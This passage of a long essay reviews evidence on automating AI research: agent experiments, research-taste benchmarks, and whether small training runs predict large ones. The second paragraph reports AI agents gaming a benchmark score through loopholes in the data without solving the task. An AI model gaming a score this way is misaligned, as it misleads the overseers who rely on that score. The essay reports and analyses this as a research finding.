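Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. A team of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they could invent methods instead of only tuning existing ones. But several of their successes came from directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. Because the runs were short, the experts could quickly find out that they had misjudged these directions.

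The agents were worse at choosing research directions. When they chose their own, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own labels. They made faster progress and ended with a higher score when each started with a different direction.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. On the coding data, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models tended to be right. Limiting how often agents could check their score stopped this only when the limit was strict, at around ten checks over hundreds of hours. Quick feedback therefore helps a learner only as far as the score reflects the goal, and it also helps the learner find loopholes faster.

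Wen and colleagues tested two ideas on new data. One worked for both mathematics and coding, and the other only for mathematics. When they tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly. Either way, the high score on small models did not guarantee a useful method for large ones. The same problem affects many other projects.

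### Success rates inside OpenAI

Research inside a company includes many tasks that are less tidy than benchmark tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

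The rates also differed by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. This doesn't fit well with the idea that AI systems do best where feedback is quickest. Someone watching a training run may wait days to learn whether a warning sign mattered, while programmers can test code for errors and speed right away. The difficulty of the task also matters, and code that serves models has to work within a large, complicated system.

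None of these figures measures strategic taste, because people chose the tasks. The September edition, also called *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), reports that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

### Choosing between proposals

The choice of what to work on is much harder to test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the task is to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why defences that do well on benchmarks fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each set, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

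Before discussion, two researchers choosing between the same two proposals for a question agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussing the proposals in pairs, researchers agreed with those in the other pair 49% of the time, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that researchers were strongly confident about after discussion, which were less than a fifth of the total.

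Baig and colleagues therefore kept only confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. A preference that matches another researcher's 53% of the time carries about 0.003 bits of information about that researcher's preference, while one that matches 77% of the time carries 0.22 bits. The filtering made each remaining label roughly 85 times as informative but removed most of the difficult choices.

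The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. With so few pairs, its true rate could be from about 50% to 70%. Nearly all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the leading models on general AI agent benchmarks.

Some of the gap may have little to do with taste. Fable 5 was right 69% of the time when the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 of them.

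The more serious limitation is that the labels are opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research, so a model's judgment could have been right even where it differed from the experts'. A model trained to match these labels would learn what safety researchers currently like, and nothing in the labels would show where those researchers are mistaken.

### Questions and designs in political science

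Hall and Myers found a similar problem when they compared models with the political scientist James Snyder. After reading summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste, each of 19 models wrote up to 15 proposals for studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which question would teach people more if its answer were still unknown.

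Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but from January 2026 they preferred the designs of almost every new leading model to Snyder's. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an event outside the researcher's control divides people or places into comparable groups. Graders still mostly judged Snyder's questions to be more valuable.

The comparison on questions was hard for the models because Snyder's highly cited papers represent the most successful ideas of a leading researcher. A fairer test might compare the models' proposals with all the ideas Snyder considered, including those he dropped.

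The human graders also didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that question quality may not be a meaningful concept in a field like political science, or that people may value some questions partly because a person asked them. If so, more feedback wouldn't help, because there would be no stable target to learn. But low agreement could also mean that question quality is real but doctoral students judge it poorly. Waiting to see which questions led to useful work could distinguish between these explanations, but that would bring back the long delay that the benchmark avoids.

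### The argument from mathematics

Patel argues that the difficulty of choosing good questions may hardly slow AI research. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that current AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that these systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

He adds that the missing ability matters less in machine learning than in mathematics. Mathematicians mostly want to understand concepts, and a proof is often valuable because it leads to a new theory. AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models more capable, whether or not anyone understands why they work. They would therefore gain more from testing huge numbers of well-defined ideas than mathematicians would from proving huge numbers of conjectures. Patel expects AI systems to match the best human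 AI researchers within a couple of years.

As an example, he cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, two years earlier because its key ingredient was already known. This supports the claim that persistence and wide reading can produce important advances, but the right ingredients are easy to identify in hindsight. A researcher in 2015 would have had to pick the right combination from many plausible ones, and it is unclear how many of those a system would have needed to test.

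Kapoor and colleagues also expect rapid progress, but they see a "growing chasm" between how AI systems perform on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most attempts to measure how close AI is to automating its own development use verifiable tasks, so they could miss the harder, open-ended part. When Kapoor and colleagues first tested leading agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents produced. Reviewers are unreliable judges of strong papers but agree much more about which papers to reject, so these rejections are better evidence than a similar number of acceptances would be. The result is early, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

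Patel accepts that AI progress in mathematics has been uneven, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that progress is fast on tasks with clear answers. They disagree about how much of AI research consists of such tasks. Patel's best evidence is that AI companies already report large gains. He cites the evaluator METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that its progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. That figure covers only well-scoped tasks, so it can't show how much the rest of the work would slow a company down.

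### Dense feedback at the lower levels

Machine learning research gives dense feedback about settings and experiments, but much less about agendas. A laboratory that runs 10,000 experiments as part of one five-year agenda would get 10,000 outcomes to learn from about experiments, but only one about agendas. Faster experiments may shorten the agenda to one year, which would help, but most of the results would still be about how to pursue that agenda, not whether another would have been better.

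How much feedback a machine learning project gives depends on its goal. If a project aims to cut the cost of training, its researchers can measure most of its success as soon as the experiments end. If it aims to offer a new way of thinking about a problem, its researchers have to wait to see whether others adopt it, as they would in any other field. Machine learning gives fast feedback on more kinds of project than most sciences do, both because its experiments are short and because it has goals that researchers can measure.

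Alignment research has fewer goals that are easy to score, though there are some, such as making a model resist a known kind of attack. Baig and colleagues point out that much of the field involves forecasting the risks of future AI systems, for which there are no outcomes yet. Other work tries to detect deception, which requires knowing what a model believes and intends. Wen and colleagues say their own problem can be graded by outcomes, "unlike most of today's alignment research".

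They conclude that alignment researchers should put more effort into designing evaluations that automated researchers can improve on without exploiting flaws. More research problems would then have quick feedback, but someone would still have to judge whether each evaluation captures the real problem. In their experiment, a model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion, as a substitute for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents could check their progress within hours, but no available score measures how well the task represents that situation. So if automated researchers improve fastest where scores are quick and reliable, they may speed up work on AI capabilities sooner than work on safety.

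## Whether small training runs predict large ones

Laboratories mostly want to know how an idea will work in a model too expensive to train more than once. They can learn this from quick, small experiments only if small training runs predict large ones.

Small runs are attractive because they take so little computation. Researchers usually increase the training data in proportion to the size of the model, so the computation grows with the square of the size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run of a model with a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) takes as much computation as 64 runs at 134 million parameters or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

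### Ranking and extrapolation

The simplest way to use small runs is to train every option at one small size and pick the winner. This works if the options keep the same order as models grow. The other common method is to train each option at several small sizes, fit a curve to the results, and pick the option with the best predicted result at the target size. The curve is a scaling law, usually of the form

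L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from using a model of limited size.
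- B/D^β is the extra loss from using a limited amount of data.

Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from the small runs. The computation C is roughly 6ND. When it is divided optimally between parameters (N) and data (D), the reducible loss, L − E, is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). If α and β were both 0.3, the exponent would be −0.15, so ten times the computation would remove about 29% of the reducible loss.

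Extrapolation can in principle catch a mistake that ranking can't. Measure computation in units of one small run, and suppose that dataset X gives a loss of 2.0 + 1.00/C^0.15 and dataset Y gives 1.8 + 1.25/C^0.15. In the small run, X wins by 3.00 to 3.05. But Y overtakes it at 4.4 times the computation, and at 100 times Y wins by 2.43 to 2.50. (Some ideas have an advantage that really does grow with scale, and a ranking at one small size will undervalue them.)

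### A test with 25 datasets

A laboratory that trains only the winner of its small runs at full size never finds out whether another option would have done better. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *DataDecide* by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. The datasets differed in their sources and in how strictly they were filtered and deduplicated. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on H100 processors.

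They then tested how often results from small models identified the better of two datasets for training the billion-parameter model, judged by that model's average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Ranking the datasets by results at 150 million parameters identified the better one in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs. A run of that size needs about 2% of the computation of a billion-parameter run.

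Small runs' 80% accuracy is about the same as that of using three years of citations to predict which of two papers will be cited more later. A small run doesn't require a three-year wait, but its task is also easier, because it predicts a somewhat larger model's score on the same tests. Many of the mistakes probably involve two datasets of nearly equal quality, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

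Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of extrapolation. The standard version fits a scaling law for the loss and then an S-shaped curve that converts loss into test accuracy. None of the eight led to better choices of dataset than a simple ranking that used the same amount of computation. One likely reason is that extrapolation needs several runs for each dataset and every fitted curve adds error, so the same computation may be better used for a single larger run. The trends for different datasets seemed to cross often, but it was hard to tell real crossings from noise.

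### Why some tests are better guides than others

The 80% is for the average of ten tests, and individual tests vary widely in how predictable they are. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, was consistently predictable with about 100,000 times less computation than the target runs. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was hardly predictable until the billion-parameter target runs were under way.

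Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, explain much of the variation with two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models trained on different datasets

noise = (standard deviation of one model's scores near the end of training) / average score

Suppose that scores on a test range from 40 to 50 across datasets, and that a single model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 over its last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model). The signal-to-noise ratio is then 10/0.5 = 20. If the standard deviation were 5, the ratio would be 2, and the last checkpoint could easily put two datasets in the wrong order. Across tests, the ratio in small models had a correlation of 0.79 with how often their scores identified the better dataset. Signal (the range) and noise (the standard deviation) were each poor predictors alone.

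Changing what the small experiment measures can raise the ratio. A test score counts only whether a model chooses the right answer, but the probability the model assigns to that answer can improve long before its choices do. The table compares how well the two measures, taken on models with 150 million parameters, predict how datasets rank at 1 billion.

| Test | Content | Signal-to-noise ratio of the test score (1 billion parameters) | Pairwise accuracy, using test scores | Pairwise accuracy, using probabilities |
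|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | School science | 21.0 | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 9.8 | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible ending | 11.8 | 74% | 95% |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 5.5 | 55% | 80% |
| SQuAD | Finding answers in a passage | 23.8 | 60% | 62% |
| Minerva MATH | Competition mathematics | 1.9 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 1.2 | 46% | 77% |

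The last column overstates how well small models predict large ones, because it uses probabilities to judge the large models as well. Someone who wants a model that solves mathematical problems cares about its answers. Magnusson and colleagues checked whether probabilities in small models predict test scores in large ones. Using probabilities raised the accuracy of predictions from near chance to about 80% for programming, but barely helped for mathematics.

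SQuAD shows that noise isn't the whole explanation. Its scores had one of the highest signal-to-noise ratios at a billion parameters, yet the small models ranked the datasets only slightly better than chance with either measure. The best datasets for SQuAD may differ between the two sizes, in which case repeating the small experiment would not help.

Noise can be reduced without extra training. Averaging the last few checkpoints raised pairwise accuracy on the combined score for 30 tests from 68.9% to 71.3%. For MMLU, Heineman and colleagues got better predictions from the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios than from the whole test. Other researchers had found wrong answer keys in many of the subjects with the lowest ratios.

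### When the training settings pick the winner

Researchers comparing datasets usually train every model with the same settings so that only the data differ, but a dataset can win because the settings happen to suit it. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM, a well-known web dataset, with a version that had more duplicates removed. In a model of 125 million parameters, DCLM gave better results on both loss and test scores. At a slightly higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), the version with fewer duplicates was better on both, so either experiment alone would have seemed to show which dataset was better.

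A simplified calculation for one training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate η, the change in loss is approximately

−η × (alignment) + (η²/2) × (curvature)

Alignment measures how well the direction that improves the model on the training data also improves it on the test data. Curvature measures how much of that improvement is lost when the step in that direction is too large. Suppose a step of size η changes the test loss by −1.0η + 5η² for dataset X and −0.9η + 3η² for dataset Y. X reduces the loss more when η is below 0.05, and Y reduces it more above that.

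A company will tune its large model's settings to the dataset it chooses, so Wang and colleagues compared small models' rankings of 23 datasets with the rankings of larger models tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates (a pairwise accuracy below about 78%) and above 0.92 at rates 10 to 100 times smaller (above about 88%). The small models themselves perform worse at these low rates, but they rank the datasets better because the curvature term almost disappears.

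This criticism also applies to *DataDecide*, which set the learning rate from model size alone. Its 80% figure therefore measures how well small models predict large ones that were not tuned for their data. The alternative, using low learning rates, has been tested less. Wang and colleagues proved that it preserves the order of datasets, but only for a much simpler kind of model, and their largest language models also had about a billion parameters.

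### Hundreds of settings for a tiny model

Tuning matters just as much when researchers compare changes to the model instead of the data. Two influential papers on scaling laws disagreed about how to spend a computing budget. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, and developers who followed it trained large models on too little text. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that affect small models most, such as how to count parameters and how to tune each model size. For about two years, small experiments had given the field quick, quantitative but misleading feedback about how to spend large training budgets.

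Lourie and colleagues tested how much tuning a reliable scaling law needs. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million. At each size they tried random combinations of settings and kept the best.

| Combinations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Still no reliable law |
| 64 | A clear law that extrapolates poorly |
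| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need so many attempts because fewer settings work well for them. Only 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four attempts therefore have a 28% chance of including at least one good combination at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger one. A 95% chance requires 37 attempts at the smaller size and 10 at the larger one.

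With only four attempts, the best result at each size depends as much on luck in tuning as on size, and the points don't form a smooth curve. The same problem affects comparisons between methods. If researchers try 100 combinations of settings for their own method and four for another, theirs may do better at a small scale only because of the extra tuning. Training both methods with several random seeds won't reveal the mistake, because the other method will use the same bad settings every time.

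Even a well-tuned scaling law becomes unreliable far from the data it was fitted to. When Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to different samples of runs, the curves agreed near the sizes they had trained but gave very different values for the irreducible loss E. At a large enough size, A/N^α and B/D^β are close to zero, so comparing two distant extrapolations mostly means comparing two poor estimates of E.

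### Where to put the normalisation layers

Lourie and colleagues returned to an old dispute about the transformer to see whether careful small experiments could have settled it sooner. The dispute was over where to put the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a manageable range. The original 2017 design put them after each block of computation (post-norm). In 2018 other researchers moved them before each block (pre-norm), which made training more stable. An influential 2019 study favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation with plenty of data. The dispute was settled only in 2020, after a theoretical analysis of how the two designs behave at the start of training.

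The new experiment used models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. For pre-norm, it tested 128 combinations of settings at each size. For post-norm, it tested more than 500 at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. By the compute comparison at the start of this section, the whole experiment took about as much computation as 4.6 training runs of a billion-parameter model.

Pre-norm was easier to tune at every size. Post-norm models often got stuck at a mediocre loss, and this problem shrank only slightly as they grew. Pre-norm also had the lower loss at the sizes tested. In the extrapolations, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if each design had its own value of E, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both had the same E.

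Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because they trusted the curves most where they were close to the data, and because a design is of little use if nobody can find good settings for it. These reasons are sensible, but they are judgments, and the researchers already knew which answer the field had reached. Someone in 2018 with the same results might have trusted the extrapolation that favoured post-norm. The experiment would have removed much of a three-year wait, but interpreting the evidence would still have taken experimental taste. A stronger test would apply the method to several open questions and measure how often it is right.

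The method also relies on models with equal loss having equal abilities. This tends to hold across architectures when the training data stay the same, so a design that reaches a given loss with less compute is better for almost any purpose. But different datasets can produce the same loss and different abilities, so researchers choosing data have to predict test scores directly, which is harder.

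### How small a model can be

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, looked for the size at which small models stop being useful guides to data. They trained models on ten datasets and measured the loss on six kinds of text. The datasets generally ranked much the same with 57-million-parameter models as with 760-million-parameter models, which took 175 times more computation. At 40 million parameters and 370 times less computation, the agreement remained high on four of the six kinds of text but was poor on SQuAD and TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Heineman and colleagues also found SQuAD hard to predict, so whether a small model is a useful guide seems to depend on the task as well as the model's size.

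A small model can be informative even if it performs no better than chance. Some of the models scored at chance on HellaSwag, but their losses still closely tracked those of the large model. A model can assign a higher probability to the right answer without yet choosing it, as in the table above.

The ten datasets were very different, and several came from a single source such as Wikipedia. These differences make the datasets easier to rank, just as including very good and very bad papers raises the correlation between review scores and citations. Choosing between similar options requires a larger model. When Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to pick individual training examples from a large pool, the benefit began to shrink once the small model used about a quarter of the large model's computation. Even then, the selected data were much better than a random sample.

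### Confirming the prediction at full size

Small experiments, however many there are, cannot show that their results will hold at a larger size, because any set of points from small models fits both a curve that continues smoothly and one that bends just beyond the last point. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) describe the claim that a scaling law exists as a claim about models outside the experiment, which only larger runs can check. Small experiments can still be strong evidence about small models, because researchers can control the conditions and repeat the runs.

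Checks so far suggest that small training runs can predict the loss of large ones. König and colleagues cite a laboratory that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with 1,000 times less computation. More recently, Marin, a project that trains language models in public, published a forecast of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters before training it. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of its Delphi models, the forecast used 300 times less computation than the training run and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

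How well small runs predict large ones also depends on the fitting method. *Meta Models* (2026) applied the standard formula to 81 small Delphi runs and predicted seven larger ones. The average error was 0.149 nats (the usual unit of loss), compared with 0.018 for the Marin team's own forecast. A laboratory that used the first method might have concluded that small runs are a poor guide, when the problem was its own analysis.

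Each of these forecasts predicts one number for one training recipe. Choosing between two recipes can be easier, because an error that affects both predictions equally cancels out, or harder, because two good recipes may differ by less than the error of either forecast. The studies that trained competing options at the target size had much smaller targets. Khaddaj and colleagues trained models of up to 760 million parameters, and *DataDecide* went up to about a billion. The largest *DataDecide* run used roughly 1/140 as much computation as the largest Delphi run, and the leading companies train even larger models.

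Those companies have private evidence from their own large runs, but normally only for the options they chose. König and colleagues point to several reports that a scaling law holds only while the mixture of training data stays the same, so a company that changes the mixture has to test the law again.

### From loss to useful abilities

Loss is the easiest thing to predict, but users care about how well a model performs tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results on 46 tests and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

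The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion about which training dataset is better. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one dataset looked better than another when researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on code. Results also differed between laboratories on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Performance followed a clean scaling law in one laboratory's experiments but rose and fell in another's, apparently because of details such as the number of answer choices.

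The 39% is compatible with the 80% from *DataDecide* because scores on a test can follow no simple curve and still rank datasets in the same order at two sizes. Forecasts can also be useful when the curve isn't simple. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), ordinary scaling laws for accuracy had an average error of 3.56% across 66 tests, and a neural network trained on the histories of earlier models reduced it to 1.99%. Whether that is accurate enough to choose between options depends on how far apart they are.

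Abilities that appear only in large models are the hardest to predict. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, note that reasoning often becomes reliable only above 7 billion parameters. When they trained larger models on more data, the models' scores on a set of mathematics problems rose. The scores of a 1-billion-parameter model were noisy and tended to fall, so a researcher who trusted that model's results would have concluded that more training was harmful.

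Koh and colleagues got better predictions by measuring the probability the small model assigned to each step of a solution written by a much stronger model, giving more weight to steps the stronger model had assigned high probability. With models of under 100 million parameters, this ranked the *DataDecide* datasets with 80.8% accuracy. But that ranking used two tests that small models can already partly do. For harder reasoning, they mainly showed that the small models' scores on this measure track the progress of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters as all of them train on more of the same data. That is easier than choosing between datasets, because small and large models both tend to improve with more data.

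van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information from models that fail a test completely. They gave the models hints, such as part of a worked solution, and varied how much help each model received. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. In simplified form, their law is

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

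where C is the logarithm of the computation used in training, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Models that score near zero without help can still reveal β₁, β₂ and β₃ when they have some. Setting H to 0 then gives a forecast for a large model working alone.

The largest Delphi model solved 25.9% of the word problems in GSM8K. An ordinary scaling law fitted to models with at least 1,000 times less computation predicted a score 13 points too low. With hints, the forecast from the same models was within 3 points. Across several families of models and three difficult tests, hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3 points.

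These results weaken König and colleagues' argument that small models, by definition, can't be used to study an ability they lack. A small model may have the beginnings of an ability that an ordinary test is too coarse to detect. But the hints come from correct solutions, so a researcher needs a set of problems and answers before making the forecast. The method can therefore only predict when models will pass an existing test, and would miss an ability that nobody has thought to test.

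## How compute and hardware change the value of an idea

The method that does better in a small experiment can do worse in a large model, even if the experiment is measured perfectly, because scaling curves can cross. The crossing may come only at thousands of times more computation. Suppose method A has an excess loss (the loss above the irreducible minimum) of C^(−0.05) and method B has 1.2 × C^(−0.07), where C is the training computation in units of 10^15 operations. Method A has the lower loss at C = 1, and method B overtakes it only when C reaches about 9,100.

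| Operations | Excess loss of A | Excess loss of B | Computation A needs, divided by what B needs for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.07 |
| 10^17 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| 9 × 10^18 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 10^21 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 3.8 |
| 10^25 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 53 |

The curves cross where C^0.02 = 1.2, so C is 1.2^50, or about 9,100 units. A is better below about 9 × 10^18 operations, which a single H100 processor can do in several hours, and B is better above that.

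Repeating the comparison at 10^17 operations would only make a researcher more confident in A. Trying several sizes would help more, because A's loss is 17% below B's at 10^15 operations and only 9% below at 10^17. But the ratio of the losses changes by less than 5% for each tenfold increase in computation. The researcher would have to measure small differences accurately, know the irreducible loss and trust the curves far beyond the largest run.

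### Gains that grow with scale

The last column of the table is B's compute-equivalent gain over A, which is the computation A needs divided by the computation B needs for the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat this gain as a function f(C) rather than the single number people often quote. If the old method uses C operations, the new one matches its performance with C/f(C).

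In experiments on models with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older network that reads text one token at a time, grew with computation. The Transformer's excess loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's to C^(−0.067), where C is computation, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation nearly doubles the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain. The measured gain was 7.9 at a high loss and 29 at a lower one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77.

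The Transformer was already ahead at every size they fitted, so researchers running a small experiment would have chosen the right architecture but greatly underestimated its value. Other small experiments would have led them to the wrong one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers found LSTMs more efficient at small scales. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues also tested methods they expected to need a lot of computation, using two model sizes. The methods hurt the smaller model's performance and made little difference to the larger one's. This is what one would expect if the methods help only above a certain scale, though these models were too small to show whether they ever help.

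Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested made little difference. In a model with 3.6 million parameters, a newer activation function made the model 1.17 times as efficient, and a newer way of encoding word positions made it 1.44 times as efficient. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. The gains also overlapped. A modern Transformer was 1.33 times as efficient as one built roughly to the 2017 recipe, whereas multiplying the individual gains would give 3.55.

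A second gain that grows with scale came from correcting the early scaling laws, after which developers increased parameters and data at the same rate. Under the formula in Gundlach and colleagues, this gain is a factor of almost exactly 1 at 10^19 operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 (a large budget in 2023), and about 18 at 10^24. Someone comparing the old and corrected rules at 10^19 operations would have found no reason to prefer either.

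They estimate that better methods together cut the computation needed at 2023 budgets by a factor of 3,360 compared with an LSTM. The switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, and the corrected scaling rule contributes a factor of 3.7. Because the gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms, which gives these two changes 88% of the total. At a budget of 10^16 operations, all the changes together might cut the computation needed by a factor of only 20.

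An idea's compute-equivalent gain can keep growing while its advantage in loss shrinks. In the invented example, B's lead in loss peaks at around 2 × 10^26 operations and then falls, although the computation it saves keeps growing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when companies have unequal budgets, the gap between their models can close on one measure of performance and persist on another.

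### How much depends on extrapolation

The fitted curves match the small models very closely, with 95% intervals of no more than ±0.001 on the exponents. But the factor of 3,360 applies to models trained with at least tens of thousands of times more computation than the largest ones in the experiment. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curve fixed at 10^16 operations, gives factors ranging from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in all these cases, so that conclusion is much more reliable than the factor itself.

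Nobody has trained an LSTM at 2023 compute budgets, and few people would pay for a run they expect to do badly. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap between the two.

Their division between the two kinds of change is also uncertain. They count mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few specialised parts of the network for each token, as a constant gain of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which this gain grows with scale. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 operations, and the other estimates 20 at 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but both suggest that the share of progress from scale-dependent methods could be higher than 88%.

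Forethought also cites a paper that found the opposite pattern for data filtering, which helps when compute is scarce but hurts when there is enough of it. A researcher who learned from small models to filter web text strictly could therefore be wrong to do the same with large ones.

### Optimisers whose advantage shrinks

Optimisers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training, are a well-studied example of a gain that seems to fade with scale. The standard one, AdamW, scales each parameter's adjustment separately, while Muon and some other newer optimisers treat the parameters as matrices. Papers introducing new optimisers often claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW.

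Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning each one carefully, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They measured speed by how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speedup from the best ones fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

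A researcher who accepted that prediction might have dropped Muon too early. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They adjusted the learning rate and weight decay according to the model's width. With the wrong adjustment, the advantage quickly disappeared.

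Some of the original researchers later reached a similar conclusion in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). They modified Muon to keep the overall size of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, this version was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. It also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, although the researchers chose the settings for both optimizers by hand.

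These results suggest that much of the decline came from how people scaled Muon up rather than from a limit on the idea. The disagreement is hard to settle because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues point out that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute. A small tuning mistake can therefore hide or create a new optimiser's entire advantage.

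Other work on Muon supports this explanation. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) predicts that a numerical shortcut that works in small models will fail in some later layers of the largest ones unless developers make it more accurate. DeepSeek-V4, a very large model, already uses a more accurate version. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) studied a change to Muon's weight decay and found that comparisons without proper tuning overstated the change's benefit roughly tenfold. The small real benefit grew with model size, but the trend is based on only three data points, and the largest model had 94 million parameters.

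A disappointing result at a larger scale can mean either that the idea is bad or that it needs different settings at that scale. Telling these apart takes experimental taste.

### Researchers look for ideas that suit their budgets

The record of past successes also depends on what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scales, but suggests that this may be because computing budgets were growing. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that needed far more computation than they would ever have, and couldn't have tested them. If budgets had stayed fixed, people might have found more ways to improve small training runs, as university laboratories already try to do.

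Cunningham and colleagues also give a simple model in which the quality of the available algorithms is useful only up to the amount of computation:

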